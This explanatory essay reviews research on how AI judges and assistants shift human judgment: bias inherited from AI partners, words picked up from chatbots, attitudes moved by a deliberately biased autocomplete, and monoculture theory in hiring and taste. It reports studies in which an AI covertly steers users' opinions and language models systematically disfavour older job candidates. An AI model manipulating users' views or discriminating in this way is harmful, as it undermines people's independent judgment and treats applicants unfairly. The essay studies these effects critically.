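The AI could have had more influence because its answers were more biased or because people trust a machine more on this kind of task. Glickman and Sharot separated these explanations by mislabelling the partner. People who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person reached 55.3% by the end, and people who saw a person's answers labelled as AI reached 54.6%. Both groups drifted, but less than the group that knowingly worked with the AI, so the answers and the label each contributed.

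The same thing happened in two other tasks. People estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by about 25 points. Their own estimates rose by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a longer version. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally.

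In the third task, people picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time at first, and 38% after seeing pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. People who looked at abstract patterns instead hardly changed (28% before and 27% after).

This is strong evidence that people's own judgments can move toward a machine's, at least while they are working with it. But the tasks were perceptual, emotional and social, so applying the result to taste is an inference. People who see 12 faces for half a second are unsure of their answer, and someone who has loved a novel for years is probably harder to influence. But a reader judging many unfamiliar poets may be nearly as unsure. People judging faces alone also corrected their early bias, but it isn't clear what would correct a shift in taste,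 since taste has no true average to return to.

### After the AI has gone

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the shift lasts. Vicente and Matute tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using a made-up medical task in which people classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI misclassified one kind of sample every time, and the people who had worked with it kept making the same mistake after it was removed, including on samples they had never seen. The result is more worrying because the task was easy enough that people did it well unaided.

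*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three more experiments with 616 people. Most of them classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, or just that AI can make mistakes, reduced the bias they carried into the second phase. But in the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI still made more errors than people who had worked alone throughout. The effect therefore continued after the advice stopped, but 25 samples are far fewer than an editor reads in a year, so the experiments give little evidence of how long it lasts.

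### Words people pick up

Spoken vocabulary is closer to taste, because "cup" and "mug" are both correct and people choose between them by habit and preference. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that was secretly set to use only one word from each of several such pairs. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked which word they preferred, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. The researchers chose at random which word each player saw, so earlier habits can't explain the difference. Only 15 players noticed the pattern.

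The researchers also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation that run to April 2026. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release than expected from words that had followed the same trend but that ChatGPT doesn't favour. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. A second study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), counted 34 AI-associated words in 22 million words of unscripted podcast talk before and after ChatGPT. That study found the same convergence, according to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026).

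By the last months of the recordings, "delve" was about 15% less common in science podcasts than expected, following a rise and fall similar to that in the CHI conference papers. Yakura and colleagues suspect that speakers dropped the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also use it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less mockery, remained more common than expected. If that explanation is right, people can reverse a convergence they notice, and the lasting changes will be those that people don't mock.

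The review also cites evidence that models overuse such words because of preference training. So the choices of a small group of raters seem to have shaped how a model writes and, through the model, how other people talk.

### Opinions that feel like one's own

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased toward one side. Their views ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position on a five-point scale than the views of people who wrote without it. This included people who accepted none of its suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three-quarters of the people who had the tool called its suggestions reasonable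 and balanced.

People's views moved less when they read the same suggestions as ordinary text, so part of the effect comes from writing alongside the tool. Warnings didn't help, whether they came before or after the writing. Warnings did help in the tissue experiments, perhaps because people there could check each sample against a simple rule. A warning that an AI may be biased is less useful to someone who can't tell which of its arguments are biased. If so, warnings would probably help even less with judgments of taste, where there is even less to check against.

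Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest how people's judgments can move toward an AI's without their noticing. The participants wrote alongside an opinionated AI and felt in control of their writing even when they accepted its suggestions. Two of them read each suggestion in full for the first four sentences, then began pressing the tab key before they had finished reading. Another disagreed with the AI's stance throughout, so the shift isn't inevitable.

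People may also come to prefer the machine's version of what they think. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers composed a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI-written version until they were happy with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words had. We can't tell from the preference alone whether the AI put into words what they had struggled to say or a fluent paragraph changed what they took their opinion to be.

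### What trained writers preferred

No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI judge's scores for stories, pictures or songs, then removed the scores and tested weeks later whether their preferences had changed. The closest evidence on taste concerns writing produced by AI.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each wrote short passages in the style of acclaimed authors such as Ottessa Moshfegh and Marilynne Robinson. Three language models did the same from an identical prompt that included 20 sample excerpts. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was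 which.

| AI passages from | Writers preferred the AI passage | Lay readers preferred the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| Models given a prompt | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| A model fine-tuned on the author's books | 62.2% | 68.9% |

The figures are shares of pairs in which most of the three writers or five lay readers chose the AI passage. The writers' large reversal doesn't show that their taste changed. They seem to have kept the same standard, and the machine's prose improved enough to meet it, probably because fine-tuning removed the clichés and overwrought phrases that had given it away. The lay readers hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.07 to 0.22), while the writers agreed moderately well (0.41 to 0.67 on quality). Years of similar training may have given the writers a shared standard before AI arrived. One of them said that the homogenising voice of AI was no different from the homogenising impulse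 of American writing programmes.

The writers' idea of good writing did change, or at least what they said about it did. A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of them which passages AI had written. Several lost confidence in their own judgment. One worried about having looked mainly for readability and chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". Another asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" Others now valued writing for the thinking and experience behind it. That moves them away from any machine judge, because a judge given only the text can't score how a person came to write it.

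Each writer had just received 15 comparisons that the AI had won, ten of them against the writer's own work, so they were probably interviewed when they were most shaken. Nobody tested whether their choices then changed. A writer who has lost confidence in her own judgment might defer to an AI score or look harder for strangeness in writing, and we can't tell from the interviews which is more common.

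### Loving a picture and hating AI art

What people say about AI art may be slower to change than what they choose. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of a popular blog judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-generated, making 542,208 judgments in total. The readers also named their favourite. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while readers with other favourites did so for the same pictures 55% of the time. After accounting for each reader's general tendency to answer "human-made" and how human-made each picture generally looked, the gap was 22.1 percentage points. It was just as large when AI had made the favourite.

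Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite. That is only slightly below the 52% of pictures that were AI-generated, so their dislike had little effect on their choice. Of those who chose an AI-generated favourite, 80% believed a human had made it. Among the people who liked AI art most, 60% chose an AI-generated favourite, and 56% of those thought it was human-made. Someone who dislikes AI art and loves a picture they think a person made has no reason to revise their opinion of AI art. So opinions of AI art in surveys could stay the same for years while the pictures people love change a great deal.

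It is unclear from the analysis whether people take beauty as a sign of a human maker or enjoy a picture more because they already believe a person made it. Chen and colleagues found the same link in an earlier experiment where 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point on the seven-point scale, a "human" guess was 11.5 percentage points more likely, even though the AI poems got higher ratings on average.

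Explicit labels may therefore give people more room to resist. In the research that Chen and colleagues review, telling people that AI made a work usually lowers their opinion of it. In the faces task, by contrast, an AI label made answers more persuasive. Perhaps people trust a machine to count sad faces but not to feel anything about a painting. None of these experiments tested how people respond to an AI's verdict on a painting, which falls between the two cases.

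### Around the loop

A feedback loop would form only if people whose judgments had moved toward the AI's then supplied the ratings that train the next AI judge. Recommender systems already have such a loop, but they record what people play, not what they think of it. The best evidence on ratings comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), in which 410 paid participants assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to excerpts from community conversations, a task where people often disagree. Some participants saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama.

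AI-suggested labels didn't make people faster, but they made people more confident, and people adopted them often enough to change the overall mix of labels significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key, the models' measured performance rose because the key contained some of the models' answers. People are therefore a weaker check on AI judges if they have seen the AI's answer first.

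| Link in the loop | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings train an AI judge | Yes, for LAION's aesthetics predictor and for preference models | |
| The AI judge exaggerates a lean in the ratings | For sad and happy faces | For taste |
| People's own judgments move toward the AI's | For faces, dots, word choice and political opinions | For stories, pictures and music |
| The change lasts without the AI | Within a single experiment | For months or years |
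| Changed judgments enter the next set of ratings | When raters can see the AI's suggestions | When raters work alone |
| The next AI judge has a narrower standard | | Entirely |

Nobody has run the whole loop for taste, or even two full rounds of it with faces. Glickman and Sharot stopped before training a second network, but their figures allow a rough guess about whether the lean would grow. The network leaned toward "sad" about five times as much as the people who trained it (15.3 points above an even split, compared with 3.1), and new participants took on about 41% of its lean (6.3 points on average). A second network would therefore learn from people with about twice the original lean. But if people lost more than half of what they had picked up before their next ratings, each round would start from a smaller lean than the last, and the loop would die out.

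The factor of five also came from unreliable answers. When the answers were nearly correct, the network copied the bias without amplifying it, and the feedback loop would fade even if people forgot nothing. Ratings of taste are unreliable in the same sense, because people disagree so much. A model that predicts the average rating, as LAION's does, is unlikely to exaggerate their preferences, since moving away from the average would make its predictions worse. The greater risk comes when a developer trains an image generator to score as highly as possible on a preference model. If 53% of raters prefer glossy portraits to grainy ones, the generator scores highest by making nearly all its portraits glossy, and the next group of raters will have grown used to those pictures.

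## When is one shared standard worse than many?

Sharing an AI judge could lead to worse decisions even if the judge never changed anyone's taste. Researchers have studied this mainly with mathematical models of hiring, in which every candidate has a true value that employers can only estimate. They compare monoculture, where all employers rely on the same judge, with polyculture, where employers use different ones.

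### Two firms and a better judge

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the second firm gets the candidate ranked second.

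Suppose that of three candidates, Asha would be worth 10 to either firm, Bram 5 and Cleo nothing. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models of error, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, a recruiter ranks Asha first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

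| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A firm hires better people on average with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both firms choose it and get 6.19 each, although each would have got 6.21 if both had kept their recruiters.

The recruiters do better together than the shared algorithm because they make separate mistakes. If one recruiter wrongly ranks Bram first, the other will probably still rank Asha above Cleo. But if the firms share the algorithm and it ranks Bram first and Asha last, neither firm hires her. Asha is left without a job 11.6% of the time when the firms use recruiters and 12.4% when they share the algorithm.

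Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that with this kind of error, however accurate the recruiters are and whatever the candidates are worth, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off. The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. And the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate judge. Some kinds of error break these conditions. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking, sharing a judge makes no difference.

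The loss in the example is only 0.2%, and the trap exists only if the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. If the factor were 3, the algorithm would rank Asha first 69% of the time, and two firms sharing it would hire people worth 13.08 in total, compared with 12.41 if they used two recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4%. So sharing a better judge can do harm in this model, but a much better judge is usually worth sharing, at least between two firms.

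### How bad can it get?

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that the best total value firms could reach with the judges available is never more than twice the total they reach when each firm chooses for itself. The ratio of the two totals is called the price of anarchy. The limit holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private judges.

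In the example with Asha, the two firms' hires are worth the most in total, 12.54, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiter. When both use the algorithm, the total is 12.39, so the ratio is 1.01. A ratio near 2 occurs only in extreme cases, such as a huge pool in which only two candidates are worth anything.

The proof assumes that for any two candidates, a judge is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, whoever else is in the pool. A judge that marks down good candidates for their accent or age can break this assumption. If a judge can be up to twice as likely to get some pairs wrong as right, the limit on the loss rises from 2 to 5. If judges can be biased in any way, the loss has no fixed limit and can grow with the number of firms. The reassuring result therefore depends on the shared judge having no strong systematic bias, and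 such bias is one of the main things people worry about.

*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that when firms share an algorithm's ranking, total value can improve greatly if they act on it strategically instead of just following it. A small publisher, for example, might not bid for the manuscript that every rival's software ranks first.

### Many firms and the shape of the errors

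Polyculture can have a much bigger advantage when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each firm makes an offer to every applicant who scores above its cut-off, and applicants accept the offer they like best. Under monoculture, every firm sees the same score for an applicant, whereas under polyculture each firm's judge makes its own independent error. An applicant under polyculture needs only one score above the cut-off to get a job, so only their highest score matters.

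Suppose Alice's true value is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.5, and a judge's score can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A single judge will score Bob above Alice 32% of the time. But with 25 independent judges, Alice and Bob will almost certainly each get at least one score close to their maximum, which is 1.2 for Alice and 1.0 for Bob. Bob's highest score then beats Alice's only about 0.2% of the time. As the number of firms grows under polyculture, they hire almost nobody but the best applicants, even though each judge is unreliable and the firms share no information. If the firms all use the same judge, adding more firms does not reduce the mistakes.

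This depends on errors being limited in range, or at least very rarely huge. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that the opposite happens when judges are occasionally wildly wrong. With enough judges, everyone gets a far too generous score from somebody, so the highest score depends on luck. As the number of judges grows, polyculture's choices approach random selection. For errors between these extremes, adding judges may make little difference.

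Both papers rely on theory and simulation, so they don't show which kind of error real judges make. AI markers that bunch their scores in the middle are unlikely to greatly overrate an essay. Human editors may sometimes love a manuscript that everyone else hates.

Monoculture also has an advantage for applicants, because anyone who clears the shared cut-off gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite. Under polyculture, successful applicants often have to settle for a firm they like less.

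### Rejected everywhere

Critics of monoculture worry most about systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker rejects the same person or work. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) gave an early formal account of how such exclusion could result from shared systems or systems built from shared parts.

Kim and colleagues, who studied correlated errors on multiple-choice questions, also simulated hiring. They had 20 language models from five companies rate how well 60 real CVs fitted 30 real job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. The systemic exclusion rate is the share of applicants whom no firm interviews.

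If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% got none. Between five and six firms choosing at random would produce the same rate (0.75^5.6 ≈ 0.20), so applicants had far fewer than 20 separate chances. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get no interview.

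But random choice is an odd ideal, because if all 20 firms had perfect judges, they would all interview the same top quarter and 75% of applicants would still get no interview. The exclusion rate therefore measures how much judges agree, not how often they are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable if some people are a poor fit for the job, and that the measure ignores that one person can take only one job.

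They then simulated a market in which each firm hired one person, and they used their own ratings of some of the CVs as the true values. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones did, but they were individually more accurate, which more than made up for the lost variety.

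### How much agreement is too much?

Any claim that judges agree too much needs a baseline. Suppose two unconnected AI models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If all the questions are equally hard, the models would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²). But if half the questions are easy, with 90% correct answers, and half are hard, with 50%, the figure is 66%. Compared with the 58% baseline, the models would seem to agree too much even though they are unconnected.

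Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, this time allowing for how hard each question was. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers had to estimate how hard a question was from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which seemed to have almost no excess agreement. The similarity between these models emerged as they added other companies' models to the analysis. They also prove that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any amount of agreement.

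On the Helm leaderboard, which has mostly well-known commercial models, they can't tell whether the models are independent or too alike for the test to work. On the more varied HuggingFace leaderboard, the models form groups that seem to reflect who built them and how, so some monoculture is real. These results weaken the evidence for shared errors in Kim and colleagues' data. They don't weaken the comparisons between models and people, which don't rely on a statistical baseline but do require choosing which people to compare the models with.

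### The same number, or different people?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against several objections. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that found the trap. Hedden and Raghavan respond to the worry about exclusion by arguing that if the number of jobs and applicants is fixed, the number of people without a job is fixed too, because a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on its list.

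In one example, three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person. A shared judge can rank the candidates in six ways, and one candidate, Cleo, comes last in two of them, so her chance of not getting a job is one in three. If each firm has its own judge, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and Cleo misses out in 12 of them, so her chance is again one in three.

The same argument applies to a grant scheme that will fund 20 projects whatever happens, where the choice of judge changes only which proposals lose. CRANE's triage tool did not reduce the money available, so for each good proposal it wrongly rejected, another could win.

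A shared standard could still be unfair if the losers always belonged to the same group. Whether one shared judge (monoculture) or many different judges (polyculture) is more likely to shut out a whole group depends on how biased the judges are. One judge seems more likely to be biased against a group than many judges are to share the same bias. If every available judge has an extreme bias against some group, monoculture is worse. If none does, polyculture is more likely to shut out a group by accident. Hedden and Raghavan point out that under polyculture, people can miss out without any judge ranking them last. Someone whom every judge ranks second can end up with nothing if every judge has a different favourite. One shared judge is also easier to check for bias.

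People might also worry that the same applicants will lose year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible judge would update its rankings as people gained experience, and that polyculture can also reject the same people repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, the other ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. B misses out, and if both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again.

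This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture shuts more people out, but it is less reassuring about bias, because we have some evidence about which case we are in. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open models from different developers on invented candidates for 76 occupations. Each model chose which of two candidates to interview, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

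If the models had chosen by independent coin tosses, about 1% of candidates would have met this definition. The rate was 5.6% for the base models, which had only learned to predict text, and 17.3% for the same models after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers. Much of the increase seems to have a good cause, since post-training made the models follow job-related qualifications more closely and therefore agree more about who was qualified.

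But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for candidates aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, compared with 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models. The gap between the highest and lowest groups widened from 5.4 to 9.5 points, although the ratio between their rates shrank.

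The study does not fix the number of jobs, so its exclusion rates would not translate directly into unemployment. But the difference between age groups would matter even with a fixed number of jobs, because it affects who gets them. A firm that switched to another of these models to avoid the bias would probably find a similar bias. Bone and colleagues contrast this with earlier evidence that discrimination varied a lot between American employers, so applicants could at least try a less biased one.

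### Effort and gaming

A shared judge could also make effort pointless. Someone who fails one interview can normally prepare better for the next, but preparing won't help if the same score follows them everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared judge can reward things people can change, such as a new qualification. Using many different judges also rewards people who are able to apply to more places. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a language model.

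One worry about a single judge is that it gives everybody the same target to game. Hedden and Raghavan think polyculture, where firms use different judges, may not be much better, since an applicant could pick one firm and game its judge. They also suggest combining many judges into one by averaging their scores, so that an applicant would gain little by fooling any one of them.

This argument covers who wins but not what applicants produce. If every magazine used the same judge, writers would have one set of preferences to write for, and stories could become more alike even if gaming the judge was no more rewarding than before.

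### One judge made from many

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared judge is worse than many independent ones if it is only about as good as each of them. But a shared judge can combine the independent judges' estimates. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates had true values that followed a bell curve, and each firm's estimate had an error about half as large as the typical difference between candidates. A shared judge that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, independent judges came close behind, and a shared judge only about as good as one firm's was somewhat worse than both.

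The combined judge does better because it uses all the information for every decision. Averaging 25 independent judges cuts the typical error to a fifth (1/√25). Under polyculture, each firm still relies on one judge, and the different judgments are combined through the market.

This solution requires somebody to maintain separate judges. Hedden and Raghavan admit that combining the opinions of many hiring managers means asking every manager, which may defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. The judges must also differ from one another. Averaging AI judges brought only limited gains on subjective criteria because they shared much of their error.

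Developers might try to train several different judges on one set of data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when this works. If a judge's mistake about someone comes from randomness in training, retraining can produce a judge that gets that person right. Retraining can't help if the data contain nobody like them. Suppose one good essay in 1,000 is written in an unusual style. A sample of 3,000 essays, the size Texas used for its exam, would have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Every judge trained on that sample could then fail the same students. Collecting more data independently would fix this.

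### What nobody tries

Hedden and Raghavan call the loss of exploration "perhaps the most compelling" objection to monoculture. If nobody gives uncertain work a chance, a mistaken judgment about it may never be corrected.

Suppose a platform recommends poems and always shows the poet whose poems have been finished by the highest share of readers so far. In the long run, 60% of readers would finish Imani's poems and 50% would finish Jonas's. But of the first five readers each poet gets, two finish Imani's poem and three finish Jonas's, so the platform stops showing Imani. Jonas's average will probably settle around 50%, above Imani's 40%, so she gets no new readers who could raise her score.

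If five platforms keep separate records and each has an independent 20% chance of making this mistake, the chance that all five drop Imani is about 0.03%. Hedden and Raghavan prove more generally that, for a choice between two options over a long enough period, people split into groups with separate records are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option than people who all share one record.

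The result describes what everyone's records would show if somebody combined them. If a platform dropped Imani, its readers would still not see her poems there, and they would be no better off unless somebody noticed her success elsewhere. The benefit therefore depends on people comparing what they find, as critics and editors do.

They also give reasons to limit the objection. Large platforms such as Netflix already explore deliberately. A few readers who ignore the recommendations or like taking risks can provide enough evidence for everyone. When each candidate can take only one job, firms can't all hire the favourite, so they have to try other people. Even then, in a simulation of repeated hiring among 100 candidates, polyculture led to better choices than an ordinary shared judge. A shared judge that began with all the firms' information did better still, and it revealed about as much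 as polyculture did about which candidates were best.

A developer can also make a single judge explore by raising the scores of candidates whose quality is uncertain. But each user would get a slightly worse choice now so that others could choose better later, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would accept much of this.

They conclude that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". They think the exclusion objection fails and the arguments about information count against only some forms of monoculture. That seems right for hiring if somebody builds the better forms. But the ordinary shared judge did worse than polyculture in their simulations, and an institution will get that ordinary kind if it buys the same off-the-shelf model as everyone else.

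### When there is no true ranking

All these models assume that each candidate has one true value, the same for everyone. This is reasonable for checking a calculation, and perhaps for hiring within one industry. But Hume's readers who prefer Ovid, Horace or Tacitus differ in taste rather than misjudge a shared ranking. Extending the models to taste is an inference that none of these papers proves or tests.

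Some results assume a scale of value that everyone accepts, so they don't apply to matters of taste. If two editors disagree about a poem and neither is wrong, averaging their scores removes a real difference in taste. The claim that the firms "hire worse people" loses its meaning without a shared scale on which to compare total value, and the reassuring limit on the price of anarchy no longer applies for the same reason.

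A shared standard still harms people with a different taste, even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose 60% of readers care most about plot and 40% about language, and five magazines all use one judge that measures plot perfectly. The minority will get only those well-written stories that also have strong plots. A magazine with a different standard would help them. Peng and Garg similarly guess that monoculture in hiring would do harm where firms want different things, because applicants' particular strengths would count for less.

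The exclusion argument also changes, because much of culture has no fixed set of places that each person can fill only once. Suppose three novels compete for two prizes. If the juries share a ranking, the same novel wins both and two novels get nothing. If each jury picks at random, they choose the same novel a third of the time, and on average 1.33 novels get nothing. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about film awards, where strict monoculture would leave more people out. They add that this might be fine if one actor really was the best. That defence is weaker where there is no fact about who is best. Unpublished stories are closer to jobs. A magazine usually wants to be the first to print a story, so a shared standard would leave the number of stories published about the same.

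Competition may limit the damage from a shared standard. If every award went to the same film, people would have little reason to watch the later ceremonies, so the organisers would have a reason to choose differently. Schools have no similar reason to mark essays by different standards.

Exploration probably matters at least as much for taste as for hiring. There may be no best poet, but a particular reader still either would or would not be glad to have read Imani. Different songs became popular in the eight separate worlds of the Music Lab experiment, and with only one world, no one could have seen that most of those songs might have been hits.

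Independent judges may also help within a community that shares a taste. Peng and Garg extend their results to groups of colleges that agree on what makes a good student, in a market where other colleges want something else. By analogy, several editors who love experimental fiction might together find the best of it more reliably than one of them would, as long as their errors are not too extreme. Editors of crime fiction might do the same by their own standard.

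How you combine judges' scores matters more for questions of taste than for questions with a correct answer. Suppose two judges give one story 9 and 3 out of 10, and both give another story 6.5. Averaging the scores picks the second story (6.5 against 6), which neither judge loves. Taking each story's highest score picks the first, which one judge loves, but this method can also pick a story that one judge has badly overrated.

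## Which judgments should stay with many human judges?

When two judges disagree about a story, an editor can average their scores or back the judge who loved it. Choosing between them means deciding what the magazine is for, which no test of accuracy can settle. Schools and funders make a similar choice on a larger scale when they decide how much judging to hand to AI.

There are five main reasons to keep a judgment with many people. They may be more accurate when the criteria are contested, may give unusual work a better chance, and can answer for their verdicts. A community may also have a right to decide for itself what it values, and judges may lose their skill if they stop judging. Accuracy and openness to unusual work are mostly reasons to have several judges who differ, whether or not they are human. The case for human judges rests more on being able to appeal a verdict, on who sets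 the standard, and on the value of judging for oneself.

### Many judges, or human ones?

The accuracy argument for human judges holds only for some criteria, and mainly for panels. A large human panel would probably beat any number of similar AI judges at telling whether an answer in an Indian language sounds natural. But GPT-5.5 agreed with GCSE English examiners more than the examiners agreed with each other, and at Durham one marker's ranking of short physics essays barely predicted another's. A student whose essay is marked by one lecturer gets none of the benefit of a panel.

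Panel members also have to form their views separately. *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, discusses an argument by Finnur Dellsén. A scientist who only wanted to be right as often as possible should defer to the consensus, even in her own specialty. But if every specialist did that, outsiders would have little reason to trust the consensus, because it is valuable only when the experts have reasoned independently.

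Reviewers who see an AI's score first are in a similar position. Suppose ten reviewers and an AI each misjudge a proposal by about 10 points, in unrelated directions. If the reviewers work alone, their average is off by about 3 points (10/√10). If each of them settles halfway between their own score and the AI's, each is off by only about 7 points, but their average is off by about 5 because they all share half of the AI's error. With three reviewers, the two methods would give equally accurate averages.

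Disagreement also helps unusual work, because an odd proposal sent to several independent readers may reach one who sees its value. But human reviewers often come from the same few departments and may share a blind spot, and a funder that wants to support risky work can do so deliberately, without relying on reviewers to disagree.

One way is a "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer fund a proposal whatever the others think. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) favours funding the proposals that just missed out. The two rules suit different aims, because runners-up are usually proposals that most reviewers quite liked, while a golden ticket can fund one that most disliked.

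### Reasons and appeals

An institution can question, retrain or dismiss a human judge, but many judges never answer to the people they reject. Grant reviewers are usually anonymous, and literary juries rarely explain why a book missed the longlist. An AI judge can produce reasons for every rejection, although those reasons may not have determined the score. Auditors can also run it on thousands of altered applications to look for bias, which no human panel would put up with.

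Whether an appeal can change the result probably matters more to the person who lost. Gemini almost never changed a mark in OPRAISE's repeat tests, so a student who asked it to look again would nearly always get the same answer. This consistency makes an AI judge attractive as a first marker but useless for hearing appeals against its own marks. A different company's model would be a little better, but it might well make the same mistake. The students in Dallas who passed after a rescore passed because people read their answers.

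This is a strong reason to keep human judges available for appeals. It is a weaker reason to have them judge everything in the first place, unless the people who lose don't know they can appeal or can't afford to.

### Whose standard is it?

Nguyen's work on metrics raises a different kind of objection. In value capture, a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or technology presents a simplified version of those values, often a number, which then comes to dominate their reasoning without their adapting it to their own circumstances (Nguyen, 2024, *Value Capture*).

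The main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* ranked the schools, some concentrated on research, some on corporate law and some on serving poor communities nearby, and applicants had to work out what they wanted. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions to try to rise in the rankings.

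Nguyen also describes a less obvious version, in which people state their values as before but use the metric to decide what satisfies them. A teacher could still say she prizes originality but use an AI score to judge which essays are original, and she wouldn't notice any change in her beliefs.

Institutions have a good reason to simplify, since people without local knowledge can use simple measures. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was larger on poor soil, and you had to know the land to say how large. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it, but a family can't tell from the acreage alone whether they can live on the land. Nguyen makes the same point about grades. They leave out most of what teachers know about their students, which lets an admissions officer compare students from schools she has never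 visited.

All of this also applies to exam marks that people award, so it isn't a special objection to AI. AI might even help, because a language model, unlike a step counter, can read an essay against criteria that one school wrote for itself, and it could do so for ten thousand schools at little cost. That is the best reply to using Nguyen's argument against AI judges. However, giving models a university's own rubric didn't improve their marking in Corsi and colleagues' tests, and a shared model may fill the gaps in every local rubric in the same way.

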